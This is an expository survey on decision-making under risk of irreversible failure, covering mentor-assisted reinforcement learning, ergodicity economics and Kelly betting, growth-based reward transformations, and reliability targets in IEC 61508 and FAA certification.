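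The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for several steps. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If so, it lets the adviser act and learns from what it sees. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, since otherwise a very unlikely danger could stop it from ever acting alone. With $N$ hypotheses, the chance of dropping the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 0.9 percent when $N = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$.

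A harmless but mostly mediocre adviser can therefore train a nearly optimal agent, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match its mentor. With a discount factor $\gamma$, Kosoy's regret per step shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of 100 million steps, these factors are 0.01 and 100, so the agent would need the adviser very rarely. However, the regret bound also grows as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds $10^{18}$ steps, even if every other factor equals 1. The method also requires a finite number of states, but a robot with a camera will hardly ever see the same state twice.

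### When the mentor errs or similarity misleads

All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a hazard of one in a million per step has a 37 percent chance of surviving a million steps, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 has a 36 percent chance. Over ten million steps, the mentor's chance of surviving falls to 0.0045 percent, and an agent that matches it will almost certainly fail too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

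A small regret can also allow a large relative increase in danger when the mentor is very good. If the mentor is a surgeon with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster over a whole career, a robot with a regret of 0.01 may have a chance of about 1 percent, which is a hundred times as high but still meets the bound.

In Kosoy's setting, a rare slip by the adviser can do more harm. The agent's safety check depends on whether the adviser might take an action, not on how often. Suppose the adviser takes a fatal action once in a billion visits to some state, and every remaining hypothesis allows for this. The action then passes the check, and the agent may take it on its first visit. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the adviser have exactly zero probability of taking such an action, which no one can guarantee for a human.

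A mentor can't rescue a car that is already too close to the wall to stop, so the agent has to recognise an unfamiliar situation while still inside the viability kernel.

The approach is weakest in its reliance on local generalisation, the assumption that the right answer for one case is a good guide to similar cases. If the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the answer for a 2.9-millimetre spot is no guide to a 3.1-millimetre one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the spots would place these two far apart. That is true, but whoever designs the description then needs to know where the jump is, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. In the extreme case where any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, they prove that no agent can succeed without asking the mentor for help on a substantial share of steps.

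Even when the assumption holds, the agent needs a detector that measures similarity without error, and Plaut and colleagues describe perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. Suppose a detector misclassifies an unfamiliar input as familiar once every 10,000 steps, and one in ten of these errors is fatal. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then one in 100,000, and the chance of surviving a million steps is about 0.005 percent.

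A mentor isn't always available, so Plaut and colleagues would also like agents to learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe. For example, someone who gets serious but not fatal food poisoning may be more careful about food for years. In the researchers' current model, however, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

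## Choosing under risk of ruin: averages over time and averages over cases

Few useful activities carry no risk of permanent failure, so people and machines need a rule for deciding which risks to take. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Some researchers argue that this rule misleads anyone who has only one life, because expected value averages over many cases and a person experiences just one.

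### The argument from a single life

The physicist Ole Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, accuses economic theory of making "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He means that economists treat the average over many runs of a process as if it were the average along one. His alternative, known as ergodicity economics, rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

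1. A person lives through one sequence of events and has no access to the others that might have happened.
2. Expected value is an average over all the possible sequences.
3. In many processes, including most growth of wealth, this average differs from what happens along a single sequence over a long time.
4. Someone who faces such a process should therefore choose whatever grows fastest over time, even if another option has a higher expected value.

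In a later article on insurance, Peters illustrates the first premise with a gambler who loses. It is "cold comfort" to him that an imagined copy of himself won, because the copy can't share the winnings.

The second premise is a definition, and the third can be proved for particular processes. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the person will face similar choices often enough for the long run to be a good guide. Someone who makes a choice only once has no long-run growth to maximise. An average over an infinitely long life is also as hypothetical as an average over a crowd of copies.

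### A bet that grows on average while most players lose

In Peters's best-known example, a player stakes all their wealth on a fair coin toss in every round. Heads increases that wealth by 50 percent and tails reduces it by 40 percent. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2 = 1.05$. Over a long run, however, about half the tosses are tails, and one head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5 percent.

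| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Players with more than $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10²³ | $1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.014% |

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few players become very rich. After 100 rounds, more than half of the expected wealth comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who has tossed at least 71 heads.

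The game becomes worth playing if the player can stake a fraction $F$ of their wealth and keep the rest. One head and one tail then multiply wealth by

$$(1+0.5F)(1-0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F - 0.2F^2$$

This is greatest when its derivative, $0.1 - 0.4F$, is zero, so the growth-optimal stake is $F = 0.25$. Typical wealth then grows by about 0.6 percent a round. At a stake of 50 percent it doesn't grow, and at higher stakes it shrinks. Expected wealth grows by $5F$ percent a round, so a player who maximises it will always stake everything.

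The 25 percent stake follows the rule now called the Kelly criterion. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable communication channel. He proved that, at fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. If the tips on an even-money bet are right 60 percent of the time, for example, the best stake is 20 percent of capital, which then grows by about 2 percent per bet.

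A player who stakes everything on Peters's coin loses nearly all their money but isn't ruined in the sense of reaching an absorbing state. With 52 cents left after 100 rounds, the player could recover the original $100 by getting thirteen heads in a row, or by switching to the 25 percent stake, which is certain to work eventually but takes about 850 rounds on average. The loss is therefore reversible, because an available policy restores the earlier situation. This requires money that can be divided without limit, as Ziemba (2016) points out for Kelly bettors in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. If money comes in whole units, betting stops when only one unit is left.

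### A robot that can be lost only once

The delivery robot of Baumann and colleagues can fail permanently, because each trip on its direct route carries a 1 percent risk that someone destroys it. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so it earns $0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$ points per trip on average. The safe route takes 20 steps and always earns 80. The direct route therefore has the higher average per trip, although a robot that keeps using it is almost sure to be destroyed.

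Baumann and colleagues present this as a case where averaging over many runs misleads. But 89.1 is the average for a robot that is still working when the trip begins. The expected total over $n$ planned trips also has to allow for robots lost earlier:

$$90\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots + 0.99^n) = 8910\,(1-0.99^n)$$

The safe route earns $80n$. For 22 trips, the direct route is slightly ahead, by 1,767 points to 1,760. For 23 trips, the safe route leads by 1,840 to 1,839, and its lead keeps growing, because the direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910. The fault therefore lies in averaging per trip, not in taking expectations. (Comparing equal numbers of trips does favour the safe route, which takes twice as long. If both robots work for the same length of time, the safe route takes the lead only after about 1,900 steps.)

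A robot that can switch routes earns the highest expected total by taking the safe route until 11 trips remain and the direct route from then on. The direct route adds 9.1 points to the expected earnings of the current trip but also adds a 1 percent risk of losing all later earnings, so it is worth taking only when expected later earnings are below 910 points.

Judging by the typical run can be less cautious than judging by the expected value. Over 50 planned trips, 61 percent of robots on the direct route survive and earn 4,500 points each, compared with 4,000 on the safe route. The median robot therefore does better on the direct route. But the direct route's expected total is only about 3,520 points, because it includes the 39 percent of robots that don't finish.

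An average over infinite time favours the safe route for any positive hazard, however small. But with a risk of one in a trillion per trip, the expected total favours the direct route unless more than about 110 billion trips remain.

### Growth or a taste for caution

Economists had an answer to bets like the coin toss long before Peters. In expected utility theory, people don't maximise expected money. Each amount of money has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and the person chooses the option with the highest average utility. Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, notes that economists readily explain a refusal of Peters's bet in this way. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, staking everything changes expected utility by

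$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 \approx -0.053$$

so the player refuses. Even someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, which implies a much weaker dislike of risk, would just refuse, because the bet's expected utility is 0.9997 times that of keeping the money.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century to explain why people won't pay much for a game with an infinite expected payout. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters acknowledges that his growth formula is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's, but he objects that utility theory leaves people free to choose other functions. Bernoulli also accepted square-root utility, which doesn't correspond to a growth rate, and Peters warns that people can pick a utility function to justify reckless behaviour. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters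 and Adamou, 2018) therefore reinterprets utility functions as descriptions of how wealth changes. Logarithmic utility suits wealth that multiplies, and linear utility suits wealth that changes by fixed amounts.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories in an investment problem. An investor puts a fraction $\theta$ of their wealth into a risky asset with expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, and the rest into a safe one with return $r$. Over time, wealth grows at the rate

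$$r + (\mu - r)\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\theta^2$$

which is highest when $\theta = (\mu-r)/\sigma^2$. Under a common family of utility functions, the best fraction is instead $(\mu-r)/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, where $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The growth rule is the case $\gamma = 1$. With returns of 6 and 2 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the growth rule puts all the money into the risky asset, while an investor with $\gamma = 4$ puts in a quarter.

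The usual argument for everyone behaving as if $\gamma = 1$ is that, over enough rounds, the growth-maximising investor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows any essentially different strategy. Paul Samuelson, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, because the size of the losses in the remaining cases matters as well as the chance of being ahead. He had made a similar point in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), and in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971) he criticised the belief that maximising growth comes close to maximising everyone's expected utility in the long run.

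Ziemba's reply to Samuelson includes a simulation that shows what is at stake. An investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake. Ziemba compared the full Kelly stake with half of it in 1,000 simulated runs:

| | Full Kelly stake | Half Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
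| Runs that ended at $1,000 or less | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Runs that lost half or more | 8.4% | 1.0% |

Betting full Kelly rather than half Kelly doubles the median final wealth but makes a heavy loss eight times as likely, even after 700 favourable bets. Ziemba concedes that Samuelson's points are correct in theory, but argues that Kelly strategies, including the safer fractional ones, remain valuable in practice. An investor who can't afford a heavy loss has good reason to prefer half Kelly, although their wealth will typically grow more slowly.

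The critics also question how much the growth rule covers. Toda observes that it does not specify how much a person should save in youth, middle age and retirement, which is a standard exercise for economics students. But his word "pseudoscience" seems too strong, since he derives a testable prediction from the rule, the fraction to invest in the risky asset.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested Peters's theory experimentally in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They gave participants gambles that either added to their wealth or multiplied it. Participants' choices fitted roughly linear utility when the gambles were additive and roughly logarithmic utility when they were multiplicative, as the theory predicts.

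*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) criticised an earlier version of this experiment. The experimenters carried out only 10 of each participant's 312 choices and kept final payments between zero and about $560, so wealth didn't really follow either process. Gambles that multiply wealth are also harder to assess, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Even without these problems, the experiment would only be evidence about how people choose, and people may not choose well when a failure is permanent.

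### Valuing whole histories

Doctor and colleagues also reject the charge that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. They argue that the theory does not describe what happens over time and does not depend on parallel worlds in which a person collects the average. The average is a way to compare options before anyone knows the outcome, and it applies equally well to a choice that someone makes once.

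When failure is irreversible, it is important to assign utility to whole histories instead of single steps. "Made 40 deliveries and was then destroyed" is one possible history of the robot, and "made 100 deliveries" is another. A history that ends early contains no later earnings, so its utility already reflects what was lost to ruin. The owner can also subtract points for other losses when the robot is destroyed, such as repairs or harm to bystanders. If these come to 910 points or more, the direct route isn't worth taking even for a single trip.

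The same method works when nothing grows. Suppose a patient with chronic pain can have an operation that cures 999 patients in 1,000 and kills the other. Let the utility of a life without pain be 1, that of death 0, and that of a life with pain $u$. The operation has an expected utility of 0.999, so the patient should accept it if $u$ is below 0.999. The growth rule doesn't apply here, because the operation happens once and health has no growth rate. But expected utility theory doesn't determine $u$, so two people who value a life with pain differently can apply the theory correctly and reach opposite decisions.

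Even for money, the growth rule can give strange advice about a short series of choices. Doctor and colleagues imagine a person with $10,000 and three rounds to play. Under process A, every round divides the person's wealth by 1,000, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Under process B, each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing wealth by $10^{200{,}000}$ and otherwise multiplies it by ten, so the person ends up with $10 million with a probability of 99.97 percent. In powers of ten, the average growth per round is

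$$\text{A: } -3 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.9999 \times 1 - 0.0001 \times 200{,}000 \approx -19$$

The growth rule therefore selects A, which means near-certain poverty, although virtually everyone would prefer B. As a defender of the rule could point out, B is disastrous for someone who plays it forever, since the catastrophe comes after 10,000 rounds on average, but the person in the example plays only three rounds.

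### When ruin counts as an infinite loss

The trouble in this example comes from the logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. This property helps explain the value of insurance, but only up to a point. In a simulation by Peters, five people repeatedly face a 5 percent chance of losing 95 percent of their wealth. The expected loss is 4.75 percent a round, but an uninsured person's wealth shrinks by 13.9 percent a round over time, because $0.05^{0.05} \approx 0.861$. Full cover is therefore worth up to 13.9 percent of a person's wealth each round, while a much richer insurer can profit from a premium only slightly above 4.75 percent. A premium between these two figures can raise the growth rates of both sides' wealth. In the simulation, people who insured one another did far better than those who maximised expected wealth and never bought insurance.

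If the loss is 100 percent instead of 95, the expected utility of staying uninsured is minus infinity, however small the chance of loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the rule, the buyer should then pay any premium that leaves them with something, even 99 percent of their wealth to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

If death counts as zero wealth, the same rule forbids crossing a road to collect a million dollars. Staying at home also carries some risk of death, so every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the rule can't distinguish a 1 percent chance of ruin from a 99 percent chance. Long-run occupancy has the same defect when permanent failure is eventually certain.

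Giving ruin a finite value solves this problem, but someone has to choose the value. Suppose a person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility can gain 10 percent at some risk of ruin. If ruin counts as having $1 left, they would accept a risk of up to about 1 percent. If it counts as having a millionth of a dollar, the limit is about 0.4 percent. The growth argument can't be used to choose between these values, because it concerns people who avoid ruin.

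### The precautionary principle as a rule against ruin

Some writers deliberately treat a loss as infinite, but only for the largest disasters. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that society should not take an action suspected of risking severe, widespread harm unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They reserve the principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably, but would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because its accidents do local damage.

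Their first argument is that small risks accumulate. If society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin as a reasonable one-off risk, the same reasoning will justify the next such risk. After 1,000 of them, the chance of ruin is 9.5 percent, and after 10,000 it is 63 percent. Their second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its total harm over time is infinite. Any positive probability of ruin then has an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

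Accumulation is a good reason to judge risks of ruin together instead of one at a time, but it doesn't show that every such risk is unacceptable. Ruin becomes certain only if the hazards sum to infinity. A society that takes ten risks of 1 in 10,000 and then stops has about a 99.9 percent chance of surviving them. Limiting the total risk would address accumulation without banning every risk.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss is harder to defend. If Earth's civilisation has a 0.01 percent risk of extinction each year from other causes, its expected future is finite, at 10,000 years. An extra one-in-a-million risk of immediate extinction then shortens that future by an average of 0.01 years, or about three and a half days, and a large enough benefit could outweigh that. People who place a special value on humanity's survival may count the loss as greater, but they don't have to count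 it as infinite.

Taleb and colleagues answer the complaint that their principle would keep everyone from crossing the road. Pedestrians look before they cross, and one person's death doesn't spread to others. Every individual life ends anyway, whereas a civilisation might last indefinitely. This is a fair reply for roads, and it distinguishes their principle from the logarithmic rule, which also applies to individuals.

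But the reply doesn't help when every collective option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose a programme to deflect asteroids has a one-in-a-billion chance of steering one towards the Earth and causing extinction, while doing nothing carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a natural asteroid impact. The expected harm is infinite in both cases, so the principle can't be used to choose between them, although one risk is a thousand times the other. Taleb and colleagues warn that preventive measures can create new dangers, and generally prefer removing a threat to adding an intervention. Nobody can remove the asteroids in this example, so the decision has to rest on comparing the probabilities.

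They make such comparisons themselves. They write that some risks are practically zero, and that an increase in the chance of ruin from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$ is "not quite worrisome". This is sensible but inconsistent with an infinite cost, because $10^{-40}$ times infinity is still infinity.

### Training programs to maximise growth

In their earlier paper on non-ergodic rewards, Baumann and colleagues argue that the growth view suits machines because it explains caution without psychology. A machine has no taste for risk that a utility function could describe. But its designer has purposes and could express them in a utility function just as well.

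Baumann and colleagues used a standard training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on a version of the coin toss that let the policy choose its stake. They ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from a wealth of 100. When they trained PPO to maximise expected wealth, the median final wealth was 0.00025. When they rewarded it for increases in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645. Always staking 25 percent of wealth would give a median of about 49,800, so PPO was still far from the best policy.

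Over the 100 runs, the first program's mean wealth was only 115, against 15,883 for the logarithmic version, but it hadn't failed at its assigned task. Over a million runs, its mean was about 48,000. It had learned to make bets whose high expected value came almost entirely from wins too rare to appear in the 100 runs.

For problems where nobody knows the right transformation, Baumann and colleagues estimate one from data. Let $v(u)$ be the variance of the next reward when the total so far is $u$. Their transformation is

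$$h(x) = \int^x \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

In the coin toss, gains and losses are proportional to wealth, so $v(u)$ is proportional to $u^2$ and the integral is a multiple of the logarithm. The program then receives the change in $h$ at each step as its reward. With a transformation learned from a single run, the median rose to about 17,500.

This method is closer to expected utility theory than the debate between economists might suggest. Let $R_t$ be the total after $t$ steps. The transformed rewards over $T$ steps add up to

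$$\big(h(R_1)-h(R_0)\big) + \big(h(R_2)-h(R_1)\big) + \cdots + \big(h(R_T)-h(R_{T-1})\big) = h(R_T) - h(R_0)$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. A program that maximises the expected sum therefore maximises the expected utility of its final total, with $h$ as the utility function. The data determine $h$ from how much the rewards vary, and this needn't match how bad a permanent failure would be for the people affected.

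Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two simulated control tasks, with five runs each, and changed the equipment after training. In one task, a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends for good if the pole falls. With a pole twice as long as in training, the transformed rewards gave slightly better results than ordinary ones. In the other task, a jointed arm reaches for a target. After the researchers lengthened part of the arm, only the program with transformed rewards still succeeded. The benefit was larger in the task without a permanent failure, but two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

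Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. Their program maximises a weighted mixture of the expected reward and an estimate of growth over time. The estimate is the $N$th root of the sum of rewards over a window of $N$ steps, with the sign of the sum kept. The program learned a winning strategy for the coin toss, and it outperformed a conventional method that also looks several steps ahead on the pole-balancing task and a simulated moon landing.

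The method has two weaknesses when failures are permanent. Its theory assumes that the program can reach every state from every other, which rules out irreversible failure. The growth estimate also depends only on the total within each window, so good steps can offset a bad one. For example, rewards of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −8 add up to 32 and give an estimate of 2, the same as five rewards of 6.4. A true geometric mean of growth factors, by contrast, would be zero if any factor were zero.

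Verbruggen and colleagues (2026), whose approach Baumann and colleagues review, change the training but not the rewards. Within one training episode, a program chooses many times between a safe action and a gamble that multiplies its wealth, and it learns from the whole sequence. With the payoffs of Peters's coin, and a safe action that leaves wealth unchanged, a program that maximises expected value should prefer the gamble until the chance of losing exceeds 56 percent. A program that maximises growth should switch to the safe action at 44 percent. Ordinary training leads to the first threshold, and training on repeated choices moves the program towards the second.

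This works because runs with enormous winnings hardly ever occur in training. If the program could average over all possible runs, the expected value would still favour the gamble up to 56 percent. Neglecting rare events makes the program more cautious when those events are lucky and less cautious when they are disasters. If the delivery robot's direct route carried a one-in-a-million risk of destroying it on each trip, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that 1,000 training trips included no such loss. In that case, the program would learn to take the direct route however bad the loss would be.

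## Numerical limits on rare disasters and the evidence for them

A program that learns from 1,000 trips will probably never encounter a one-in-a-million loss, and neither will its testers. Regulators of chemical plants, railways and aircraft nevertheless set limits on much rarer disasters. They also treat a system's downtime and its chance of failing as separate quantities, and limit whichever matters for the system's function.

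### Availability and reliability

Availability is the share of time a system works, which is one minus the occupancy of the failed state. Reliability is the survival probability, meaning the probability that the system has not failed so far. The book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes the standard engineering vocabulary, which gives long-run unavailability as mean down time divided by the sum of mean up time and mean down time. For Gershwin's unreliable machine this is $p/(p+r)$, as before.

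Either quantity can be high while the other is low. A machine that goes down for a minute about once a week has high availability but low reliability. An undersea cable that runs for 20 years and then takes a year to repair is very reliable over any one month but available only 95 percent of the time.

### Why a safety valve's downtime matters

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, uses one measure for systems that have to act no more than about once a year and another for systems that act more often or continuously. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next.

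A valve that shuts off a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high belongs to the first group. As Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a failed protective system isn't hazardous until a demand occurs. Its measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which the standard defines as mean unavailability. A railway signal belongs to the second group. If it shows green when it should show red, the failure itself is likely to be hazardous, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Calculation of PFH*, so the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). Each measure has four bands, called safety integrity levels:

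| Safety integrity level | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

An explosion is permanent, but the valve's downtime isn't, and the explosion happens only if the pressure rises while the valve is down. Hence

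$$\text{accident rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}$$

Suppose the valve develops hidden faults at a rate of $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or about once in 57 years, and that staff test it once a year and repair any fault they find. The chance that it is down climbs from zero just after a test to $\lambda \times 8{,}760 \approx 1.75$ percent just before the next one. The average is half that, 0.88 percent, which is in level 2. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, the accident rate is $0.1 \times 0.0088 = 0.00088$ per year, or a 2.6 percent chance of an explosion over 30 years. Monthly tests would cut the average downtime by a factor of 12 and the 30-year risk to 0.22 percent. Reducing occupancy is worthwhile here because the reactor explodes only when the valve is down. Faster repairs barely helped the steel frame that Nardin and colleagues studied,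 because an undamaged frame could also collapse.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, covers two complications, imperfect tests and failures with a common cause. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the valve's possible faults, those faults build up for the whole 30 years, and the average probability of failure on demand rises from 0.88 to about 3.4 percent. A second valve would reduce the 0.88 percent to about 0.01 percent if the two failed independently, but to only about 0.05 percent if 5 percent of faults disabled both at once. The product also assumes that demands are no more likely when the protection is down, which would be false if lightning could both raise the pressure and burn out the valve's electronics.

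When demands are frequent, the product greatly overestimates the accident rate. With a pressure peak every hour and a yearly test, it predicts an explosion about every five days. But the reactor explodes at the first peak after the valve fails, so the accident rate is roughly the valve's own failure rate, once in 57 years. According to a note in the standard, quoted in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation*, engineers should calculate the PFH of the last layer of protection before an accident from its unreliability, and the PFH of any other layer from its unavailability.

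Unavailability can badly understate the risk of software failure. The same chapter considers a safety program that restarts instantly after giving a wrong answer. It is never unavailable, so its PFDavg is zero by definition, even if it gives a wrong answer to one demand in ten. Another note in the standard counts failures caused by the demand itself, but it is hard to see how these fit a definition based on downtime.

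### One in a billion flight hours

An airliner's flight controls work continuously and a crash is irreversible, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of failure per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", with an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. The limit is $10^{-7}$ for conditions that would seriously injure or kill a few people, and $10^{-5}$ for those that would significantly reduce safety margins.

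The figure of $10^{-9}$ goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a target of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all systems. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave $10^{-9}$ for each.

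The FAA describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. A limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour doesn't quite guarantee this for a popular aircraft. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 450 million hours, and a condition exactly at the limit has a 36 percent chance of occurring at least once. A hundred such conditions would cause 45 crashes on average. The FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, even if the applicant calculates that the failure is very unlikely.

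The rules for hidden failures also use occupancy. A crash may happen only if a backup has failed unnoticed and the main system then fails too. The FAA's example multiplies a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is present by a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour for the second failure, which gives $10^{-9}$ per hour. To stay within 1 in 1,000, a backup with a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour needs a check every 100 hours. The calculation is the same as for the reactor, with the main system's failure as the demand.

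### What a clean record can show

Because an aircraft can crash only once, nobody can confirm a rate of $10^{-9}$ by watching one aircraft. The evidence therefore comes mostly from systems that haven't failed yet.

Suppose that $n$ independent trials produce no failures, and let $p$ be the unknown probability of failure in each. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give it a 5 percent chance satisfies

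$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 rockets fly without a loss, the upper limit on the loss rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, by what statisticians call the rule of three. This means that if the rate were higher, a record with no losses would have had less than a 5 percent chance, which is not the same as a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent.

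The rule makes it hard to show that a single system is safe. If a machine has survived $n$ hours, its hazard could still be $3/n$, which would give it only a 5 percent chance of surviving another $n$ hours. Guaranteeing a 99 percent chance of survival at the same confidence requires a failure-free record 300 times as long as the period ahead, or 3,000 years for a ten-year mission. A fleet can accumulate those years in parallel if its members are alike and fail independently. The hazard must also not rise with age, because running 3,000 machines for a year each gives no evidence about wear in the ninth year.

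For a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. If the fleet of 5,000 completed its 450 million hours without a failure, the upper limit would still be $6.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, nearly seven times too high. That evidence would be complete only when the fleet retired, too late to help its passengers.

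Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. With about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, it takes some 270 million miles without a death to show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. It takes about 5 billion miles to show that the cars' death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, because the test then has to include enough deaths (about 43) to distinguish the difference from chance. In the report version, they put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

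*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, objects to treating a test as if it started from complete ignorance. It argues that nobody builds a car without many precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. For example, engineers might be 90 percent sure that their system's failure rate is $10^{-9}$ per hour. If the alternative is a serious design error with a rate of $10^{-5}$, a million failure-free hours reduce its probability from 10 percent to about 0.0005 percent. But if the alternative is a subtler error with a rate of $10^{-7}$, its probability only falls to 9.1 percent, and the expected failure rate remains about ten times the target. Testing can rule out gross errors quickly, but confidence about subtle ones has to come almost entirely from other sources. The post agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

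### Fault trees and software

Engineers usually arrive at $10^{-9}$ by calculation. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. If the aircraft is lost only when two hydraulic systems both fail, and each fails with probability $10^{-5}$ on a one-hour flight, the calculated probability of losing the aircraft is $10^{-10}$. This helps because testers can check a rate of $10^{-5}$ in 300,000 hours, while the combined rate is far too low to test.

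This works only if the tree includes every route to disaster and the failures are independent. If 1 percent of hydraulic failures have a cause that disables both systems, such as a burst tyre that cuts both sets of pipes, the probability is $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher. The FAA therefore expects separate studies of what equipment shares a compartment, what outside events could hit several systems, and which design or maintenance errors could recur in all of them. It recommends Markov models when the order of failures and repairs is too complicated for a tree.

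Independent failure is a fair assumption for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that it can't be assumed for software, and that no practical amount of testing can replace that assumption.

A program that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing would therefore take an expected 1.14 million years to produce a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

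Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

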